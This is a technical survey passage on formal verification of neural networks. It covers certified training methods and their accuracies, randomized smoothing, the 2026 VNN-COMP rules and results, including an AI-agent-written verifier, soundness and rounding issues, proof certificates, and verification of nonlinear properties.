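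Large adversarially trained networks are still mostly too hard to verify against ℓ∞ perturbations. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran branch and bound on seven-layer convolutional networks for up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the verifier proved robustness for 1.2% of the first 500 test images at radius 2/255 and for none at 8/255. Over the whole test set, the networks still classified 73.26% of images correctly under attack at 2/255 and 41.62% at 8/255.

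It did better on TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger photographs in 200 classes. It proved 17.4% of the images robust at radius 1/255, while 34.17% survived attack. Melis and colleagues give about 0% for a similar network, but they extrapolate from ten images. This is weak evidence that the figure is near zero, because a verifier that could prove 17.4% of all images would still fail on all ten in a random sample about 15% of the time.

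### Making the bound the loss

Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the logits, with t the correct class, this is

log(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)),

where the sum runs over the rival classes. The loss is small when every margin is large. Adversarial training computes it at a point that PGD finds, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the perturbation set. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. If mᵢ is a proved lower bound on the margin over class i, the loss is

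L_ver = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

Every true margin is at least mᵢ, so the true worst-case loss can't exceed L_ver. Gowal and colleagues computed mᵢ with intervals and minimised a mixture,

κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_ver.

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, while the radius grows from zero to its final value. Training is unstable without this gradual start.

The small network from the earlier sections shows how this loss affects the weights. Its interval bound on the margin is −1.5, so L_ver is about 1.70, although the true worst-case loss is only 0.47. Suppose training can change only a factor w in y₂ = w(h₁ + h₂). The interval bound is then 2.5 − 4w, so training lowers w from 1, and the interval proof succeeds once w is below 0.625. The network was already robust at w = 1, so its response to the input has been cut by more than a third only to make the proof succeed. In a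 real classifier, that response helps distinguish the classes.

Most later methods try to relieve this pressure:

- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and linear functions for the margins.
- SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates intervals from a small box around it, instead of from the whole perturbation set.
- TAPS uses intervals in the first part of the network and an attack in the rest, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel.
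- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_ver, where L_PGD is the adversarial training loss.
- CC-Dist and AD-CERT, both from 2026, add an adversarially trained "teacher" network. CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's last hidden layer, and AD-CERT trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities.

Apart from CROWN-IBP, these methods use losses that can fall below the true worst-case loss. A sound verifier checks the trained network separately, so this doesn't weaken the final guarantee.

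The choice of verifier matters more at small radii. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, an incomplete verifier proved robustness for 51.35% of CIFAR-10 images on an MTL-IBP network at radius 2/255, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, the increase was from 34.64% to 35.44%.

### Current certified accuracies

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods on the same seven-layer network, with the same verifier and careful tuning. The table combines its accuracies for ordinary training with the highest certified accuracies in the 2026 comparisons. MNIST is the handwritten digit dataset, and all radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

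| Dataset and radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Same, after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 98.53% | 99.25% | 99.50% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Intervals, retuned | 94.00% | 98.52% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.08% | 79.21% | 91.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT (best ReLU network) | 35.84% | 53.69% | 91.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 40.39% | 54.84% | 91.27% |
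| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 30.67% | 39.75% | 47.96% |

The AD-CERT and SortNet figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the retuned figures come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma reports 14.12% certified accuracy at radius 1/255 and 28.62% accuracy on unaltered images.

SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that its output cannot change by more than its input does. This property gives a certificate directly. SortNet leads at 8/255 but is well behind at 2/255, with 56.94%, and on TinyImageNet, with 18.18%.

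Progress has varied widely with the dataset and perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, interval training reached 52.85% in 2021, about 12 points below the current figure. At 8/255, it reached 34.97% the same year, and five years of new methods for ReLU networks have added less than one point. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the oldest method listed has the highest figure. The 2026 comparison obtained that figure by trying 300 configurations per method, and most of the methods it retuned also beat their published results.

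Differences of less than about half a point mean little, because repeated training runs vary by that much. Researchers in this field also commonly tune settings on the test images. When the 2026 comparison tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse, so the table somewhat overstates performance on new data.

### Why the loosest relaxation trains so well

Tighter relaxations have usually trained worse networks, even though they give upper bounds closer to the true worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al.) compared several relaxations and traced the problem to whether the loss is continuous as the weights change and how sensitive it is to small changes in them.

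CROWN's rule for choosing the lower slope can make the loss discontinuous. An example is h = ReLU(x + b) with x in [−1, 1], where the neuron's input ranges from b − 1 to b + 1. For b slightly below zero, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound on h is 0. At b = 0 it sets the slope to 1, and the bound drops to −1. Gradient descent can't account for this jump, because the gradients on either side don't reflect it. The interval lower bound stays at 0 throughout.

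Part of the sensitivity comes from the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l). Both u and l depend on the weights of all the earlier layers, so in a deep network the bound contains products of many such ratios. Interval bounds involve only sums and products of the weights, with occasional cut-offs at zero.

If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should help tight relaxations. De Palma cites Balauca and colleagues (2025), who do this by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights. Still, Mao and colleagues conclude that intervals remain the most effective relaxation for training.

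Another explanation is that interval training brings the network's layer-by-layer intervals closer to the tightest possible for that network. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that it does this and that training with other relaxations does not. The measured gaps between the share of images certified and the share that survive attack are consistent with this explanation. For interval training at 8/255, Mao and colleagues certified 35.28% of images, and 35.48% survived attack.

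Careful tuning also weakens the paradox that looser bounds give better results. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, CROWN-IBP, which uses the tighter bound, certified up to 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for intervals, and was more accurate on unaltered images (76.33% against 69.18%). Intervals did better only at 8/255, where they certified slightly more images (35.35% against 34.41%). The best CROWN-IBP runs at 2/255 kept substantial weight on the linear bounds until the end of training, while those at 8/255 reduced it almost to zero.

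These results are consistent with the theorems, because the barrier applies to a fixed network and certified training changes the network. Tighter relaxations are exact on more networks, but this helps little if gradient descent has trouble finding those networks.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Although the gap at 8/255 has nearly closed, much of the loss from relaxations now appears as lower accuracy on unaltered images instead of as failed proofs. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives 91.27% accuracy on these images, and the more accurate of two adversarial training methods that Mao and colleagues tested gives 78.95% at 8/255. AD-CERT gives 53.69%. Training for resistance to attacks therefore lowers accuracy by about 12 points, and training for provability lowers it by another 25.

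The drop in accuracy is smaller in easier settings. At radius 2/255, the same adversarial training method reaches 89.18% accuracy on unaltered images, and AD-CERT reaches 79.21%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, their accuracies differ by less than a percentage point.

Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing α, the weight on the interval loss. Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because a heavily constrained network misclassifies many images it could otherwise have certified, but then dropped sharply.

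De Palma found that a teacher network can also recover some accuracy. Over six training runs at a radius of 8/255, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 54.13% to 55.18%, with no clear change in certified accuracy. He suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

### Statistical certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids relaxations altogether. It runs the network on many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p > 1/2. Then the label of the smoothed classifier can't change within an ℓ₂ distance of

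σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

The method treats the network as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture. However, a program can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each smoothed prediction takes many runs of the network. De Palma notes that smoothing works best for ℓ₂ perturbations, so its results aren't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ accuracies above.

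## What the annual competitions show

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own methods. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020, is more neutral because its organisers run every tool on the same problems. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the best tool solved 94% of the problems in the main track. However, under the rules, the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the scores are weaker evidence of soundness than of speed.

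### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 100 images for the same classifier. The benchmark's proposer sets the time limits, which are supposed to total at most six hours (two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this). A tool gets 20 seconds per instance on some benchmarks and 20 minutes on others.

Each team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the others have fewer processors and a GPU. In 2026, ten tools ran on a GPU machine. The three tools that ran without a GPU placed ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

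A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for no answer. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and they count a negative total as zero. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, although one has 12 instances and another has 1,080.

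Participants vote on which benchmarks to include. Benchmarks supported by at least half of the participants form the regular track, and any others with at least one vote form the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks and 245 instances.

### The 2026 results

The table gives the regular-track results that Ladner and colleagues report. Each tool's place in 2025 comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The maximum score is 2,400. Rejected answers include wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples.

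| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Rejected answers | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | new |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 | 4 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | new |
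| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | new |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | new |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 | new |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 | new |

α,β-CROWN had the top score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks and received credit for all 245 extended instances. Vibecheck was again second in the extended track, with 574 points to α,β-CROWN's 600, and PyRAT was third with 478.

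The winning approach in both years combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. Several lower-ranked tools represent sets of values differently. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that track how neurons depend on shared inputs. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which describe a set of values by linear constraints on a few variables. NeuralSAT combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers that learn from failed cases.

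The scores from the two years aren't directly comparable because the 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks and ranked only seven tools. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth largely because it had 86 answers rejected on safenlp, a text-classification benchmark, and 8 on another benchmark, which reduced its score on both to zero. If it had left those 94 instances unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third.

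α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate also depends on the mix of problems. Nearly a third of the regular instances come from safenlp, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these instances. Without them, its success rate is 91%.

Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 190 came from five benchmarks of image classifiers: 77 from small vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100 networks, 28 from fully connected networks, 23 from a TinyImageNet network and 22 from networks with certified training. No tool proved any property on a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of its 45 instances.

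### A minimal tool and an AI-written one

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the problem unsolved if all three fail. It never splits a problem into cases. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered it to show how much a user could achieve without specialist knowledge or large computers.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Most violations on these benchmarks are therefore easy to find, and the more elaborate methods mainly add proofs. An exception is a benchmark of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so it is no longer useful for distinguishing good verifiers from basic ones.

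Vibecheck, which came second, was written almost entirely by an AI programming agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. It scored within 3% of α,β-CROWN, had or tied for the top score on 15 regular benchmarks, and had no answers rejected. Nnenum, an older verifier from the same group that runs without a GPU, came eleventh.

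Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". Its success suggests that an AI agent can now do much of the engineering needed to turn published methods into a competitive verifier. But Bak is a leading researcher in the field, and the code of several rival tools is public, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same.

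### How large the verified networks are

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. The table compares seven of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
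| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Sentence classifiers (safenlp) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

VGG16 is a classifier for full-size photographs. Some of its properties let an attacker change only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel leaves most neurons nearly constant, so few are unstable and the relaxation has little error. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in less than half a minute each, but needed 17 to 19 minutes for each of the other three, close to the 20-minute limit. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15.

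The image generators and lattice networks are also large, but they have only two to five inputs, so a verifier can split on the inputs instead of the neurons.

The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5% of their properties. To make verification possible, the proposers kept the networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads each, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with batch normalisation. The perturbation radius is 1/255, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

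Deployed language models are far larger transformers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger of these vision transformers. The competition's limits of a few minutes per instance exclude some networks that a verifier could handle with more time, but longer limits would still leave verifiers far short of handling models the size of GPT-3.

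The safenlp benchmark involves a language model, but the proofs don't cover it. The proposers used the model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, then trained a small classifier on these lists. One version of the classifier detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all of their number lists. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in this box, but other rephrasings of the sentence may fall outside it.

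### Whether the proofs are correct

The organisers check every counterexample but have no similar check for proofs. A tool that reports a false property as proved loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Under the scoring rule, a tool that answers "proved" without any proof gains points on average if other tools find valid counterexamples to fewer than 1 in 16 of those answers.

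SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs it can find, and returns "unsat" if those outputs satisfy the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs and rejected only two of its answers.

ACT's result on the vision transformers is more puzzling. ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, in about a second each, while no other tool proved more than 123. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, however, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, but the competition provides little evidence either way. The benchmark's proposers removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues award ACT the full score without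 comment. Without ACT's result, α,β-CROWN would have scored highest on this benchmark, and its total would have been about 2,383.

Two synthetic benchmarks address this weakness more directly. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, encoded as networks with one hidden layer. The encoding is similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete, and the correct answers are known in advance. Four tools (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) solved all 100 instances, and α,β-CROWN usually took less than a second. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the hardest formulas as their size grows, whereas these are random formulas with at most 100 variables. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 properties.

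SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 instances on two ordinary-looking networks. Many of the instances contain deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45, vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Five tools each proved 14 properties.

α,β-CROWN's only rejected answer of the year was also on SoundnessBench. No tool found a valid counterexample for that instance, so the rejected answer was presumably an invalid counterexample and not a false proof. NeuralSAT's eight rejections there were on instances with valid counterexamples, but the published results don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. The distinction matters: Agate's 955 rejections came mostly from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which says nothing about the soundness of its proofs.

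### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof about real numbers can be wrong about the program that actually runs. Networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant decimal digits. Consider a network with one input x in [0.5, 1] that computes

h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) and y = h − 16,777,216.

In real arithmetic, y equals x, so y is always at least 0.5. In single precision, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 for every x in the range, and y is always 0. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would prove a property that the running network violates on every input.

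Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but smaller rounding errors can still matter when the margin is close to zero. The verifier's own calculations also have rounding errors. It can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes it somewhat slower. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

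The 2026 rules allow counterexamples a tolerance only on the network's output, which the organisers compute in one fixed software environment. The input must lie exactly inside the perturbation set, since a tolerance there would enlarge the set and could make a true property false. A counterexample that needs the output tolerance still earns full points, but it does not refute another tool's proof.

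The results appear to contain an example of this. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, the organisers accepted 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN, which covers every instance. They also accepted 17 counterexamples each from vibecheck and PyRAT, so they must have given full points for both a proof and a counterexample on at least one instance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule makes such borderline verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the software that runs the network.

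Another approach is to verify the code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single activation functions to whole networks. Each program has a correct verdict established in advance, for example by building the answer in or by testing every possible input. The programs follow the conventions of the main competition for software verifiers, so tools designed for ordinary code can analyse them.

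### Proof certificates

Users would not have to trust a verifier if it recorded its reasoning in a form that a small, separate program could check. For ReLU networks, such a certificate can use Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with nonnegative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction.

In the small network's case where both neurons are on, a counterexample would need y₂ ≥ y₁ (counting a tie as a violation), which here means 2x₁ ≥ 2.5. The perturbation set requires x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling this gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, and the two inequalities together imply 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers, 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second. A certificate for the whole proof lists the splits and gives multipliers for every final case. It must also include a justification of the neuron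 bounds behind any triangle relaxation. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, which it can do with exact fractions.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this kind for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. They argue that it gives stronger independent guarantees and could let theorem provers use neural network verifiers the way many already use SMT solvers.

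Certificates can be very long. The hardest quadrotor proof that Zhou and colleagues completed required over a billion subproblems, and a certificate would need an entry for each one unless the verifier could merge some of them. A certificate in exact arithmetic also applies only to the real-number network, so it would not detect the rounding failure in the example above. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

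### What the rankings leave out

The benchmarks are not a random sample of verification problems. Participants vote on them, and at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from research groups that also entered a tool. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven. People who build verifiers are well placed to know which problems are difficult, but they also tend to choose problems their own tools can process. On one of the team's benchmarks, which concerns the stability of neural controllers, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 instances and no other tool solved more than nine.

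The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the share of instances solved is not a certified accuracy. This filtering also partly explains why SuperSimple proved nothing on those benchmarks.

For the benchmark on certified training, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems from six networks, and it timed out on only 5%. He then selected 60 problems, deliberately including a larger share of slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them in the competition. One of the six networks has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, slightly above AD-CERT's 65.08%, and classifies 83.54% of unaltered images correctly.

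Teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks, many of which return from year to year. NNV's developers choose a different procedure for each benchmark. A user with a new network would have to find good settings without this preparation, so the tools probably work less well on unfamiliar problems than in the competition. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say that it runs without tuning. The organisers' ideas for future editions include less tuning and a fixed set of benchmarks for measuring progress between years.

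Most instances also concern a single run of a network, whereas a controller acts repeatedly and each action changes the network's next input. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a separate competition category for such systems, in which tools analyse the network and the physical system together over time. A few VNN-COMP benchmarks come close to this. They build the system's equations of motion into the network and check a single-step condition that guarantees safe or stable behaviour over many steps if it holds throughout a region.

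## Nonlinear properties and the experiments that tested them

Most properties in the competition concern whether one output stays above another. Qin and colleagues argue that users often need something else, because a network usually works inside a larger system whose behavior is what matters. If a self-driving car's vision system mistakes a dog for a cat, the error may be harmless, but mistaking a tree for another car may not be. Local robustness treats both errors alike. In 2019 they defined three nonlinear properties, extended the triangle linear program to handle them, and tested the method on small networks. The proofs were nearly as strong as attacks allow for one property and weaker for the others. There is little evidence that such proofs help identify better networks.

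### Three properties

The first property concerns the meaning of labels. Let dⱼ be the distance in meaning between an image's correct label and label j, with distance 0 for the correct label itself. The average distance under the classifier's probabilities must not exceed a threshold τ:

Σⱼ dⱼpⱼ ≤ τ, where pⱼ = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ).

The second comes from physics. A network receives the state of a swinging pendulum, which consists of its horizontal position w, height h and angular velocity ω, and predicts the state (w′, h′, ω′) a tenth of a second later. A pendulum of mass m and length L has energy

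E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½mL²ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction only removes energy, so the prediction should satisfy E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω). This inequality is quadratic, and it involves the network's input as well as its output.

The third concerns a program that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. If N images show the digits i₁, …, i_N, the expected error of the sum must stay small:

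Σ |(j₁ − i₁) + … + (j_N − i_N)| · p(j₁ | x₁) ⋯ p(j_N | x_N) ≤ τ.

The outer sum runs over every possible reading (j₁, …, j_N), so it has 100 terms for two images and 10,000 for four. Errors can cancel. For example, a network that reads a 1 as a 5 and a 5 as a 1 violates local robustness on both images but still gets the correct total of the digits.

The first and third properties are defined as if the system drew its label at random from the softmax probabilities, but most systems take the most likely label. Suppose two images both show a 1, and the network gives each a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 5. Adding the most likely digits gives the correct sum, 2, but the expected error when the digits are drawn at random is 1.6.

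### Convex-relaxable specifications

To verify F(x, y) ≤ 0, Qin and colleagues first compute a box S_out that contains all the network's outputs, using bound propagation. They call a specification convex-relaxable if a program can efficiently compute a closed, bounded and convex set C that contains the graph of F, meaning every point (x, y, z) with x in S, y in S_out and z = F(x, y). The verifier then solves one optimisation problem:

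- Maximise z.
- Require (x, y, z) to lie in C.
- Connect x to y through the layers, with a triangle in place of each unstable ReLU.

The objective is linear and the constraints are convex, so this is a convex problem.

If the maximum is at most 0, the property holds. When the real network runs on any input x in S, its hidden values satisfy the triangle constraints, its output y lies in S_out, and the point (x, y, F(x, y)) lies in C. The run is therefore one of the candidates in the optimisation problem, so F(x, y) can't exceed the maximum.

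The definition doesn't require C to be tight. If a program can compute any lower and upper bounds on F over the two boxes, the boxes and that interval together form a valid C. Nearly every property of practical interest is therefore convex-relaxable, and what matters is how loose a particular C is. Even a perfect C would leave the error from relaxing the ReLUs. Salman and colleagues note that their layer-by-layer convex framework can also handle any nonlinear specification.

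### Relaxing the softmax

The fraction in the softmax is awkward to relax, but for a fixed threshold it isn't needed. Its denominator is positive, so multiplying both sides of the semantic property by it gives an equivalent condition:

Σⱼ (dⱼ − τ) exp(yⱼ) ≤ 0.

Each exponential now depends on a single logit. If yⱼ lies in [l, u], the verifier replaces exp(yⱼ) with a variable aⱼ that satisfies

exp(yⱼ) ≤ aⱼ ≤ exp(l) + (exp(u) − exp(l))(yⱼ − l)/(u − l).

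The right-hand side is the chord, the straight line through the two ends of the curve. The region between the curve and the chord is convex. To keep the problem linear, Qin and colleagues replace the curved lower limit with several tangents.

Labels closer than τ have negative coefficients, so the maximisation pushes aⱼ down onto the true exponential, and the relaxation adds no error for these labels beyond any error in the tangents. It uses the chord only for the more distant labels.

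As an example, take three classes at distances 0, 0.1 and 1 from the correct one, with τ = 0.2. Suppose that the logits lie in [3, 4], [2.5, 3.5] and [0, 1]. The condition is

−0.2 exp(y₁) − 0.1 exp(y₂) + 0.8 exp(y₃) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is largest at y = (3, 2.5, 1), where it equals −4.02 − 1.22 + 2.17 ≈ −3.06. The chord is exact at the ends of its range, so the relaxation gives the same value and the proof succeeds by a wide margin. The expected distance is at most 0.113.

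These ranges can't prove local robustness, because they allow y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 3.5. If the network produces the logits (3, 3.5, 0) for some input in the perturbation set, the label changes to the nearby class, but the expected distance is only 0.08.

The semantic property can also fail when the predicted label is correct, so neither property implies the other. Suppose there are two classes at distance 1 from each other, and the logits are 1.0 for the correct class and 0.9 for the other. The second class then has probability 1/(1 + exp(0.1)) ≈ 0.475, so the expected distance is also about 0.475, and the semantic property fails at any threshold below that.

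Digit sums work similarly. Multiplying out all N denominators turns each product of probabilities into the exponential of a sum of N logits. The range of that sum is as wide as the N separate ranges added together, and the chord's error grows quickly with width. The chord is at most 0.21 above the exponential on [0, 1] and at most 1.52 above it on [0, 2].

### Relaxing quadratic properties

For the energy property, the verifier puts the number 1, the inputs and the outputs into one vector v, so any quadratic F is a weighted sum of products vᵢvⱼ. As in the semidefinite relaxation of ReLUs, it replaces each product with a new variable Xᵢⱼ, which makes F linear in X, and then restricts X in three ways.

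Suppose each vᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ]. First, Xᵢⱼ satisfies the same kind of linear bounds as the products in attention. One is

Xᵢⱼ ≥ lⱼvᵢ + lᵢvⱼ − lᵢlⱼ,

and the other pairings of lower and upper ends give three more. Second, each square lies between the true parabola and its chord:

vᵢ² ≤ Xᵢᵢ ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)vᵢ − lᵢuᵢ.

Third, the matrix X − vvᵀ must be positive semidefinite.

A simplified pendulum shows how the size of the box matters. Ignore the height, choose units in which ½mL² = 1, and suppose the network always predicts ω′ = 0.9ω. The change in energy is ω′² − ω² = −0.19ω². If ω lies in [1, 2], the true maximum is −0.19. The relaxation uses the chord for ω′² and the exact parabola for ω², which gives

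2.43ω − 1.62 − ω²,

and this never exceeds −0.14, so the proof succeeds. If ω lies in [1, 3], the true maximum is still −0.19, but the relaxation's maximum rises to 0.19 and the proof fails.

The semidefinite constraint helps when F contains products of different variables. For example, (p − q)² is never negative, but with p and q in [−1, 1], the first two kinds of constraint allow its lifted version to be as low as −2. The semidefinite constraint keeps the lifted version nonnegative.

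The energy formula has no such mixed products, so in theory the semidefinite constraint can't tighten its bound. In any solution found without the constraint, setting every mixed Xᵢⱼ to vᵢvⱼ satisfies the constraint and leaves the energy unchanged. Qin and colleagues nevertheless report that adding the constraint let them prove the property for 0.9% more test points at small radii and up to 4.8% more at larger ones. The gain presumably comes from another difference between the two implementations.

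### How tight the bounds were

Each experiment compared the share of test examples with a proof to the share for which a search found no violation. For the classifiers the search was PGD with 20 random restarts. For the pendulum it was a grid of 239,000 points, which is feasible because the state has only three coordinates. The table also includes a fourth property from the paper's appendix, which requires a classifier never to become too certain. (Its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, must stay at or above 0.1.)

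| Property | Parameters | Radius | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance at most 0.23 | 860,000 | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 |
| Expected error of a two-digit sum at most 1 | 15,880 | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 |
| Same | 15,880 | 6/255 | about 13 |
| No increase in pendulum energy | 120 | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| Same | 120 | 0.06 | 22.05 |
| Entropy at least 0.1 | 15,880 | 2/255 | 19.9 |
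| Same | 15,880 | 6/255 | about 44 |

The semantic result is impressive for a seven-layer network, and each proof took only 3 to 10 seconds. But Qin and colleagues had trained this classifier with Wong and Kolter's method, which makes networks easier to verify.

The threshold of 0.23 is also lenient. The classifier labels CIFAR-10 photographs, and the distances between labels come from WordNet, which arranges English words in a hierarchy. Two animals or two vehicles are at most 0.22 apart, while an animal and a vehicle are 0.26 to 0.28 apart. A classifier can therefore put all its probability on "frog" for a photograph of a cat and still pass. If the rest of the probability stays on the correct label, the classifier must put at least 82% on labels from the other group to violate the property. A classifier that gives all ten labels equal probability passes for every image, with an expected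 distance between 0.19 and 0.23. Many examples probably satisfy the property by a wide margin, so even a loose bound could verify them.

A proof of semantic consistency is only as meaningful as the distances it uses, and the WordNet distances are questionable. Automobiles and trucks are at distance 0, and birds are closer to frogs (0.08) than cats are to dogs (0.13).

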